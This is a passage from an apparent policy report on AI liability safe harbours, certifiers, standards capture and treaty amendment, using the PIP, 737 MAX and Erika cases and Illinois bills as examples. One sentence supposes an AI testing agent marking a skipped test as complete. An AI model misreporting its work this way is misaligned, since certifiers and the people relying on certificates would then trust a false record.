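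A process certificate could therefore support a modest presumption that the developer ran the tests it claims and acted on the results as its procedures required. It would not prove that the procedures were good enough, so the claimants in B could still rely on the missing unattended runs.

The auditor's file would also be useful to victims. If the auditor had reproduced the developer's tests, it would have its own copy of the results and a record of what it had asked for and not received. A treaty could require the auditor to give that file to claimants in every country. Developers would probably resist and might show auditors fewer candid documents, so the treaty would have to limit how claimants could use the file outside the lawsuit.

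## Certified products that proved unsafe

Other industries have relied on certifiers far longer than AI developers have. Some certified products caused disasters, and courts and investigators then reconstructed what the certifiers had checked. The best-documented examples include a breast implant, an airliner and an oil tanker.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Under EU law, it could sell them only with approval from a notified body, a certifier that a government designates but the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

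TÜV approved the quality system of the breast implant maker PIP in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. The system covered PIP's procedures for design, manufacture and final inspection. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved the implant design, which PIP had submitted 19 days earlier. The design file specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but since October 2002 PIP had been filling many implants with an unapproved gel that could cause inflammation.

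TÜV's auditors gave notice of their visits and checked PIP's purchasing department. According to France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation (2023), PIP's purchases of approved Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, even though it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its records but never falsified the Nusil figures, so the auditors only had to compare Nusil purchases with implant production to notice the discrepancy. Employees hid the unapproved gel when they knew an audit was coming, and the lower court concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed it. French health inspectors found the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later.

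Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies work to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients can claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). A notified body has no general duty to visit unannounced, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but it must take all necessary steps when there are signs that a device may break the rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because there was no evidence that TÜV had any such signs. In 2020, in another patient's case, the same court accepted that a notified body can owe damages.

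French courts were more willing to hold TÜV responsible. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found it liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed this, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2023 it confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance, since the missing gel purchases were a sign that something was wrong. It left a lower court to decide the period for which TÜV is liable. The fraud began in late 2002, but the auditors could not have noticed it before their audit in November 2004. A woman who received her implants in 2003 may therefore have a claim only against the bankrupt manufacturer.

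In 2017, a Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay about 20,000 women an advance of €3,000 each, but the final sums were still undecided. PIP's insurance covered only harm suffered in France.

If the certificate had protected PIP from liability, the women would have lost little, because PIP could not pay them. A treaty that protected only manufacturers that actually met the standard would not have covered PIP, because PIP used the wrong gel. The women would have lost far more from a clause that also protected the certifier, the only solvent company they could sue.

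### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of the 737 MAX in 2017 without examining every system itself. American law lets the FAA delegate checks to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the agency's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wing met the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings activated the software repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. In a later review, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

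The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, examined the approval. It found that the FAA was too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to properly assess what Boeing proposed to check, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The FAA had assigned too few specialists, and there were signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held the FAA's approval powers (Insurance Journal (2019)). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel also found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the software and that the FAA's requirements had not kept pace with increasingly complex aircraft.

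In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about when MCAS could activate, and agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a penalty of $243.6 million. One of the two pilots was the only person tried, and a jury acquitted him. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge rejected the guilty plea it then negotiated with them. He dismissed the case in November 2025 after the two sides reached a new settlement worth $1.1 billion. In the civil courts, Boeing accepted responsibility for compensating the Ethiopian Airlines victims' families and settled most of the claims. The FAA does not appear to have paid any damages.

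The plane's certificate was valid on the days of both crashes. If it had given Boeing immunity, the families' claims against the company would have failed unless the law made an exception for fraud. Even then, Boeing could have argued that its pilots misled the FAA group responsible for training, not the engineers who approved a design that relied on one sensor. Boeing did not admit the deception until more than two years after the first crash, and the acquittal of one of the pilots would also have helped the company. Under existing law, the families did not have to prove fraud, because American courts generally do not treat FAA approval as a complete defence to a claim over an aircraft's design.

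### The tanker Erika

The Erika, a 24-year-old tanker, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 19,800 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It held certificates from the Italian company RINA, a classification society (a private body that writes technical rules for ships and checks that ships meet them). RINA certified for the owner that the ship met RINA's rules. It also acted for Malta, where the ship was registered, in issuing the safety certificates that international law requires.

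RINA surveyed the *Erika* during repairs in Montenegro in 1998 and again in November 1999, less than three weeks before it sank. RINA renewed the ship's classification that month although its own records noted substantial corrosion in a ballast tank (La Mattina, 2016, *Judicial Developments in the Erika Case*).

The Cour de cassation (2012) reproduced the Paris appeal court's findings on the repairs. RINA's instructions required replacing any deck plate that had lost more than 15 percent of its thickness. Experts calculated that the shipyard should have replaced 56 tonnes of deck plating, but it replaced only 3.6 tonnes. The steel thickness report listed parts that did not exist, and the experts concluded that it could not reflect real measurements. RINA's surveyor was supposed to check and countersign that report.

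In September 2012 the court upheld the convictions of the owner's representative, the head of the ship's management company, RINA, and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship. RINA and Total were each fined €375,000. The 1992 oil convention channels claims to the shipowner, and the court held that this also protects a classification society unless it acted with the kind of intent or recklessness that would remove the owner's liability cap. It found that RINA had been reckless, so RINA was liable under ordinary French law.

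The claimants in the criminal case won €203.8 million, according to IOPC Funds' *Sinistres dont les FIPOL ont à connaître* (2013). Total had already paid €171.3 million voluntarily after the first trial. RINA paid €35.8 million, while ITIC's *ERIKA* (2024) puts the disaster's overall damage at roughly €500 million. The owner's insurer paid €12.8 million, the limit of the owner's liability, and the international compensation fund paid €116.9 million.

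If a valid certificate had freed the owner from liability, the owner's insurer would have saved €12.8 million. The fund would probably have paid that sum instead, because its payments were still below the limit for one accident, so the loss would have fallen on oil importers.

### What an exception for fraud would cure

A certificate can mislead a court because the standard was poor, because the certifier checked badly or because somebody deceived the certifier.

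| Case | Poor standard? | Poor check? | Deceit? | Would a fraud exception have helped the victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Partly: no general duty to visit unannounced | Yes: nobody compared gel purchases with production | Yes | In law, but the manufacturer was bankrupt |
| 737 MAX | Partly: rules had fallen behind the technology | Yes: too few specialists, too little involvement | Yes, about information for pilot training | Perhaps, after a dispute over what the deceit affected |
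| Erika | No: RINA's rules required new steel | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |

The Erika best shows how little a fraud exception may cover. The owner knew about the heavy corrosion, but RINA's inspector was also familiar with the ship's poor condition, according to Blank Rome's *Erika Process*. The owner could hardly have deceived RINA about a condition its inspector already knew. The false thickness measurements might support a fraud argument, but claimants would have to prove who invented them and who believed them.

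Courts can also narrow an exception after lawmakers write it, as they did with Michigan's exception for drug companies that had misled the FDA. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars damages claims based on fraud against the FDA. Three years later a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Michigan's exception, so that patients could use it only if the FDA had found that it was deceived. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court divided four to four in 2008. In an AI treaty, a similar reading would let the certifier decide whether victims may sue, which would be a poor arrangement because a certifier that admitted being deceived would often be admitting that it had checked carelessly.

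Drafters could avoid these problems with wording such as "A developer may not rely on a certificate if it gave the certifier false or incomplete information about the model. Any court hearing a claim may decide whether it did." This wording would apply even if nobody had lied, which is important for AI. If an AI testing agent marked a skipped test as complete, the certifier would rely on a false record, but an ordinary fraud exception would not apply because no person had intended to deceive the certifier.

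Even the wider wording would not help the victims in the port case, where the developer told the certifier the truth and the gap was in the standard. Poor checks by a certifier need a different rule, under which the certificate gives no protection if the certifier failed to follow the required procedure. Exceptions like these do not help when the standard itself is poor, and victims can then be compensated only if courts remain free to find that a careful developer would have done more than the standard required.

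### The accidents that certificates prevent

The PIP breast implants, the Boeing 737 MAX and the oil tanker Erika all had certificates that looked sound until the products killed people, made them ill or polluted beaches. Victims or governments recovered money because the certificates did not settle liability. These cases are an argument against safe harbours, which would have left the cost of the certifiers' mistakes with people who had no influence over the checks.

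Supporters of safe harbours can fairly answer that these cases are a biased sample. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 products would cause a disaster without inspections, and that inspections prevent 27 of them. The public hears about the other three disasters and courts examine them in detail, but nobody sues over an implant that a certifier rejected or a corroded tanker that a surveyor kept in port.

This is a strong argument for certification but a weaker one for a safe harbour. Companies in all three industries needed certificates to sell or operate their products, and most remained liable after an accident. Aviation became much safer under that combination, so the inspections could prevent the 27 disasters without any protection from liability. A safe harbour adds safety only if it persuades companies to submit to checks they would otherwise refuse. That may be true of frontier model developers,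 but then the protection only has to be large enough to persuade them and does not have to be immunity.

### Making the certifier pay

Some supporters would protect the developer from lawsuits and let victims sue the certifier instead. This would keep somebody responsible and give the certifier a reason to check carefully, since it may have to pay for accidents.

RINA paid about 7 percent of the estimated damage from the Erika oil spill. TÜV Rheinland, with revenue of about €2.5 billion a year, could probably survive a judgment of several hundred million euros, but few organisations that test AI models have comparable income. Suppose the certifier must pay instead of the developer, and one certificate in a thousand leads to a $3 billion accident. The expected cost is $3 million per certificate, which a frontier developer could afford on top of the fee. But if the accident came after the tenth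 certificate, the certifier would have collected only $30 million towards the $3 billion. It would need insurance for the difference, and an insurer willing to cover the certifier could cover the developer directly.

Without compulsory insurance, the rule would favour certifiers with few assets. They risk little and can charge less, so developers would have a reason to choose them.

Certifiers also claim immunity. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that victims of a fire on a Boeing 707 could not sue the American government over the plane's certification, because Congress had kept the government immune for such policy decisions. RINA argued before the French courts that it had acted for Malta and shared Malta's immunity. The trial court rejected this. The appeal court accepted it in principle but found that RINA had waived immunity by taking part in the proceedings, and the Cour de cassation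 agreed about the waiver. La Mattina reads its judgment as confirming the immunity, while IOPC Funds considers the question still open.

Later rulings have gone against certifiers. When a ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people, survivors and families sued its certifier, RINA, in Genoa. RINA claimed the immunity of Panama, where the ship was registered. In May 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let the case go ahead, as Agence Europe reported. The Court reasoned that a certifier applies rules written by others, and that the law stops a ship from sailing if it loses its certificate. It therefore concluded that RINA had not exercised public powers, subject to checks by the Italian court. France's Cour de cassation (2019) also rejected an appeal by the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classified the tanker Prestige and disputed the French state's right to sue it.

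Even without immunity, a certifier may owe victims no duty of care. In 1986 a classification society's surveyor let the damaged cargo ship Nicholas H continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank a few days later. The cargo owners lost about $6 million but recovered only $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was capped, so they sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords rejected the claim in 1995, partly because it would have upset the division of risk under the international rules on carriage by sea and added another layer of insurance. The importers in the port case could expect the same result in an English court unless the treaty provided otherwise.

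A treaty would therefore have to create the certifier's liability itself, require insurance and exclude immunity. Governments might resist excluding immunity if their own institutes did the testing, and an international agency would normally be immune in national courts. The treaty would also have to specify whether the certifier is strictly liable or liable only for its own negligence. Under a negligence rule, the claimants in the port case would recover nothing from the certifier, because it ran the required tests correctly. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for gaps in a standard that somebody else may have written.

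## Who writes the standards, and the risk of capture

The port developer passed its certifier's tests because the standard did not require long unattended runs. Developers' own staff often know best where a standard has such gaps, and many of them help write it. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms come to control the rules meant to restrain them. Firms have much more reason to seek that control when complying with a standard shields them from liability.

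### What a weak standard is worth

Under strict liability, the developer in the earlier example that could pay for a $10 billion disaster chooses level C, the most careful, whatever the standard requires, so it would gain nothing from a weaker standard. Under a safe harbour, lowering the standard from C to B saves it $30 million per model but raises the expected harm to victims from $40 million to $100 million.

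If the industry releases 20 such models a year, the weaker standard is worth $600 million a year to a handful of companies. It also adds $1.2 billion of expected harm to victims, but spread across 100 million people that is $12 each, and few of them would follow a standards committee's work over that amount.

A company may also push for a stricter standard that its competitors cannot meet. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often cannot monitor how people use them, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. If certification required such monitoring, a company that offers its models only through its own servers would gain an advantage over open-weight rivals. The requirement might still be a good idea, which makes this kind of influence hard to recognise.

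### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the EU AI Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, classed 55 percent of the committee's 143 members as representatives of companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten as civil society. This does not prove that the companies got the standards they wanted, because national delegations cast the votes. But employers usually pay for their experts' time, so a large company can send several people to every meeting, while a patients' group may struggle to send one. The EU subsidises some consumer, environmental and trade union bodies to take part, but they have no vote.

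In the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, each participating country's standards body has one vote, and the American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the committee's experts by employer. Countries B, C and D could all vote there, but a country without AI laboratories may have few experts to send and would then mostly vote on drafts written by others.

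Expertise can matter more than votes. An engineer on the committee might know from her company's logs that port agents start to fail after 30 hours alone. She can probably keep a test of long runs out of the standard just by saying nothing, because officials are unlikely to ask for a test of a failure they have never heard of.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was better protected from industry control because the Commission appointed independent academics to chair the drafting. Even so, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model developers got separate workshops with the chairs, while most of the roughly 1,000 other participants had far less access. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also objected that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

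The separate workshops served a practical purpose, because the code is voluntary and the Commission needed developers to sign it. The companies still did not get everything they wanted. The final text generally requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, and Meta refused to sign. Outsiders cannot tell which changes came from good technical arguments and which from the fear that companies would refuse to sign. If signing had also reduced the damages a developer owed, developers would have had a stronger incentive to sign, but also far more reason to fight over every clause.

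### The Illinois bill

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have let developers write the standard themselves. State senator Bill Cunningham filed it in February 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The model must have done this either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

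To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release summarising its test results. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards. The developer had to disclose in it whether it used outside evaluators, but did not have to use any, and could redact trade secrets. No authority had to approve the protocol, and the bill set no minimum for the tests, so a developer could avoid liability by following a protocol that promised little. The protocol and report requirements did not apply to a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated.

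A developer with a similar protocol also counted as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the requirements adopted under article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or if it signed an agreement letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Neither option required anyone to conclude that a model was safe. The European option would have tied damages in Illinois to a text drafted under the European Commission, so lobbying in Brussels could have affected American victims who had no say there.

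The shield also applied only to the largest harms. A careless developer whose model caused $900 million of property damage would have remained liable for all of it, but at $1.1 billion it might have owed nothing. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses some of the same thresholds to impose strict liability. The shield, like the first draft of SB 813, might not have covered the lost business in the port case.

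OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson told WIRED that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, April 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and testified for a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require independent audits (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that SB 3444's sponsors were setting the bar "very low", since a developer's state of mind typically does not matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities.

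By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said the company had backed the bill as a step towards harmonised national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbour as an endorsement. That explanation fits the bill's text poorly, because the bill imposed almost no duties of its own. Publishing the protocol and the report was only a condition of the safe harbour. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI called legislating an iterative process.

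On 22 May, the last committee deadline, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote on the bill, which does not appear to have moved since.

Illinois passed SB 315 instead, a successor to SB 3261 that both companies endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes him as saying that many federal politicians are "captive to special interests". The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits start in 2028 and that developers can face penalties of up to $1 million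 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the developer still writes the safety framework that the auditor checks and still picks the auditor. The auditor's report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. Under section 30, the law does not limit existing rights or remedies, so victims can sue as before. A developer therefore has less to gain from a lenient auditor than it would under a safe harbour, although it may still want to avoid a penalty or an embarrassing report.

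The outcome in Illinois is evidence that public criticism can defeat a generous liability shield, at least when a leading developer joins the critics. But in New York, where the RAISE Act also required third-party audits at first, lawmakers removed the requirement after companies objected, according to the newsletter Transformer. It also reported that a quarter of federal lobbyists now work at least partly on AI. It cited a New York Times analysis that found the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to be the largest donor in the 2026 midterm elections, at $115.5 million, though the firm has interests besides AI.

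### Private certifiers in competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government would set safety goals and license several private regulators. Every developer would have to hire one but could switch. The regulators would compete to cut costs and find better ways to check compliance, such as AI tools that monitor a developer's models.

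Dean Ball's *Framework* draws heavily on this idea but would make joining voluntary and give developers who join a safe harbour from liability for users' misuse. He compares AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the fraudster used a phone. He prefers several private bodies to one public regulator, partly because he expects competition to stop rules from growing steadily more complex and expensive. When he published the plan, he was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813.

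Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and he proposes several safeguards against this. Certifiers would have to audit each developer once a year. A government commission would periodically audit and relicense the certifiers, and it could revoke a licence for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations. Developers that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the safe harbour. If a certifier lost its licence, all its clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients.

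The threat of revoking a lenient certifier's licence may be too weak to deter developers from using it if revocation affects only later accidents. Suppose four developers share a certifier that saves each of them $30 million a year in testing, and each has a 1 percent annual chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. For any one developer, there is about a 3 percent chance each year that one of the other three causes a disaster. If the government then revokes the licence and the developer needs three months to find a new certifier, its expected unprotected liability in that time is about $25 million. The threat therefore costs it about $750,000 a year, much less than the $30 million it saves.

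The safeguard becomes much stronger if revoking a certifier's licence also removes the developer's protection for the disaster that prompted the revocation. On the figures used here, a developer that could pay in full would then prefer the stricter certifier if it thought the chance of revocation after its own disaster was above 30 percent. Victims of that disaster could also recover damages, which they could not if revocation applied only to the future.

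Evidence from finance casts doubt on competition as a safeguard. Becker and Milbourn found that as the credit-rating agency Fitch gained market share, its older competitors, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting which companies would default. Ratings also had legal value, because many rules let banks and insurers treat highly rated bonds as safer. The law professor Frank Partnoy has long argued that issuers therefore bought ratings as a kind of regulatory licence, even when the ratings contained little information. A certificate that qualifies a company for a safe harbour would have the same kind of legal value.

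### Insurers as referees

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues against private certifiers mainly by comparing them with credit rating agencies. Weil, who had told Fortune that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible", thinks that developers who choose and pay their certifiers will push them towards leniency. He doubts that revoking licences would solve this, because to catch lenient certifiers the government would need experts able to second-guess technical judgments, and a government with such experts would have much less reason to use private certifiers.

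Supporters of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Weil replies that when it began in 1894 it was backed by fire insurers, who needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but he thinks the system still works because their customers are usually the people at risk and want safe products. But victims of an AI disaster, like the hauliers in country D, may have no connection to the developer.

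He would require frontier developers to buy liability insurance and leave their liability intact. Insurers would judge the risk and set the premium, and they could demand safety improvements as a condition of cover. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. Policies would cover the whole company and run for a year, and a new frontier training run or an open-weight release would trigger a fresh assessment.

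| Proposal or law | Who writes the safety rules | Who picks the checker | What a good result brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | The developer | Nobody has to check | Immunity for the largest disasters |
| SB 315 | The developer, on topics set by law | The developer | No protection from damages |
| Hadfield and Clark | Private regulators, within public goals | The developer | Compliance with a legal duty |
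| Ball | Private certifiers | The developer | Safe harbour for users' misuse |
| Weil | Insurers, through policy terms | The developer, by choosing an insurer | A lower premium |

Developers could also shop around for a lenient insurer under Weil's plan, but an insurer that is too lenient would eventually lose money on claims. Those claims may be many years away, however. Suppose a developer needs $5 billion of cover and has a 1 percent annual chance of a disaster, which makes the fair premium $50 million. An insurer that charges $20 million wins the business and has a 90 percent chance of paying no claims for ten years. Its managers may have collected their bonuses and left before it pays one. Before 2008, bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA promised to cover losses on mortgage securities. They were regulated and had their own money at risk, but they still badly misjudged the risk. Ambac's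 parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

Weil accepts part of this criticism. He thinks premiums will not reflect extreme, very unlikely disasters, because no insurer could pay for them. For those he would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and make them liable for false ones. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that corporate bond ratings became lower and less informative after the US Congress made it easier to sue rating agencies in 2010, as though the agencies were protecting themselves. Insurers liable for false assessments could react similarly by calling every frontier model dangerous.

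For disasters that insurers can afford to cover, his plan is still better than a safe harbour backed by a paid certifier, because victims keep their claims and somebody has the money to pay them. Neither plan prevents capture for the worst disasters.

### Which remedies have worked

The best evidence for assigning auditors at random comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator. For a randomly selected group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants also polluted less. Because the experiment changed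 several things at once, it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked alone.

Finance has not tried the full set of measures. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2010 to study a system for assigning rating agencies to certain securities, but the commission never adopted one. Still, there is evidence that who pays affects ratings. Standard & Poor's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1974, four years after Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change and rose to about the same level afterwards.

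A treaty body could copy Gujarat by choosing each developer's certifier at random and paying it from a levy on all developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so twenty audits a year would cost a small fraction of the $1.4 billion that one certificate saved the port developer. But few organisations can test frontier models, and a random choice among three offers little protection if all three, like METR, depend on the developers for access.

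Public inspection of private auditors has a better record in finance. Since 2002 an American oversight board, funded mostly by fees from listed companies and brokers, has inspected the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments admitted its inspectors and others refused. Lamoreaux compared auditors in the two groups of countries and found that those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The arrangement resembles an AI treaty in that the inspectors came from a country whose investors stood to lose money.

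Exposed countries have a similar power in shipping. Under a 1982 agreement, European ports inspect foreign ships regardless of their certificates and detain dangerous ones. They also publish ships' performance by flag state and classification society. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied Swedish inspections and estimated that a ship had about 63 percent fewer deficiencies at its next inspection. Under an AI treaty, B, C and D could have the right to test a certified model themselves and, if the model failed, to suspend the certificate's effect in their courts.

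A seat on the committee is a weaker remedy. Every member of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, can vote, but in 2017 the research group InfluenceMap found business representatives in the delegations of about 31 percent of the countries at one environmental meeting. If D gets a seat on an AI standards committee but can't afford to hire its own expert, a developer may offer to supply one.

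Rules to keep certifiers independent of AI companies are easier to write than to assess. Ball suggests that certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, that people who recently worked in the industry stay off certifiers' boards, and that the law limit the proportion of certifiers' staff who used to work in the industry. SB 813 has some similar rules for its auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed, American law stopped audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. Studies of earlier audits mostly found little connection between such services and bad audits, so the ban's benefit is uncertain. Strict rules could also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

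Withdrawing a certifier's licence is the most drastic remedy, and governments rarely use it. Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron, gave up its right to audit listed companies in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. Its clients moved to the four remaining large firms. When one of those, KPMG, admitted to fraud over tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million and let it survive. In shipping, the EU withdrew its recognition of Russia's classification society in 2022, but it did so as a sanction over the invasion of Ukraine. If only a few bodies can certify frontier models, a treaty authority would be just as reluctant to close one, especially if all its clients would lose their liability protection at once. EU shipping law also lets the Commission fine a classification society, and an AI authority with a similar power could punish a certifier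 without leaving its clients uncertified.

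## Keeping the treaty's safety standards up to date

Even a standards body free of industry influence would have to revise its tests constantly. OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyberattack test the first time AISI used it. Treaties change far more slowly. In November 1976, governments adopted a protocol to replace gold francs with Special Drawing Rights (SDR) in the 1971 oil fund convention, but it didn't take effect until November 1994, according to i-law's database entry *Protocol 1976 to the International Convention*.

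### Fixed and moving references

A treaty or law incorporates a standard by reference when it adopts the standard by naming it. A static reference names one fixed version, and a dynamic reference covers whatever version is current. The Texas AI law uses a dynamic reference, because its defence depends on the latest NIST profile. American federal agencies may adopt only a specific edition of an outside standard, and must amend their own rule to adopt a later one.

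With a static reference, everybody knows which version of a standard governments agreed to. But if that version doesn't cover long unattended runs, the port developer keeps its liability cap until governments amend the treaty, even if every expert already knows about the problem.

The main objection to a dynamic reference is that a technical body can change people's legal rights without a vote in any parliament. Suppose B's parliament ratifies a treaty whose standard includes a test of long unattended runs, and the port model fails it. The developer gets no certificate, so a haulier who loses $300,000 can claim all of it. If the standards committee later drops that test, the model qualifies, the $600 million cap applies and the haulier's share falls to $60,000.

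Defenders of dynamic references reply that the parliament accepted the procedure when it ratified the treaty. ICAO already changes private rights this way when it raises the Montreal Convention's liability threshold. But ICAO only adjusts the threshold for inflation, whereas an AI committee would have to judge which tests matter. The objection is a good reason to let governments refuse a new version of the standards, but not to make them ratify each one.

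### Consent by silence

Amendments to most of the technical rules in SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, take effect unless enough governments object. Under article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended*, a committee of governments adopts these amendments by a two-thirds majority. Governments then normally have two years to object, although the committee can shorten this to one. An amendment fails if more than a third of the member governments object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later, so even the fastest amendment takes 18 months.

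The older treaty on load lines, which limits how heavily ships may be loaded, requires two thirds of governments to accept most amendments expressly. i-law's *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* lists the 1971 amendments as still not in force. In 1995 governments agreed to extend a zone with lighter rules off Australia to include the port of Gladstone. Six years later, the director of the oil fund could not tell whether this small change would take effect.

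Governments seem to rarely object to SOLAS amendments. Among nearly 60 entries for amendments adopted up to 2018, i-law lists one British objection, a one-year delay for Egypt and a one-year exemption for Panama. When a government objects, other governments no longer have to accept its ship certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Under a similar rule for AI, if A objected to a new test, its developers could keep their old certificates, but B, C and D would not have to accept them on that point.

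The tonnage rule lets countries with large fleets block an amendment. An AI treaty that counted computing power instead would probably give the United States a veto.

ICAO can act faster because two thirds of its governing council can adopt a standard, which takes effect within about three months unless a majority of member states disapprove. Under article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a government that cannot or chooses not to follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the standard is an amendment. Governments can therefore opt out of a single rule without blocking it for others, although they do not always report their differences.

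Opting out also affects certificates here. Under articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that failed an international airworthiness standard when it was certified must carry a note of the failure and may fly into another country only with that country's permission. Under a similar rule, B could decide whether a certificate that omitted long unattended runs should count. Under a rule like the one in the 2009 convention on hijackings, which defers to the airline's home country, A would make that decision for B's importers.

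### The oil fund's list

The 1971 oil fund's experience is the most relevant, because a shipowner who breached a safety convention on the fund's list could lose the refund. IOPC Funds' *Replacement of Instruments Enumerated in Article 5.3 of the 1971 Fund Convention* (2001) says the rule was meant to encourage owners to follow the listed conventions by "indirect financial inducement".

The drafters foresaw that the safety rules would change. Under article 5, amendments "of an important nature" applied automatically once they had been in force for twelve months. The fund's Assembly, in which each member government had a seat, could also replace a listed convention with a new one on at least six months' notice. Any government could reject the replacement for ships flying its flag until it joined the new convention.

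The automatic route soon failed. In April 1979, months after the fund started work, the Assembly noted that it could not replace outdated provisions if the amendment was not "important" under the convention concerned. It decided to do nothing for the time being. In October 1981 it added a 1978 SOLAS protocol to the treaty's standards, and agreed that later amendments by the SOLAS committee would not meet the definition of "important" and so would not count automatically.

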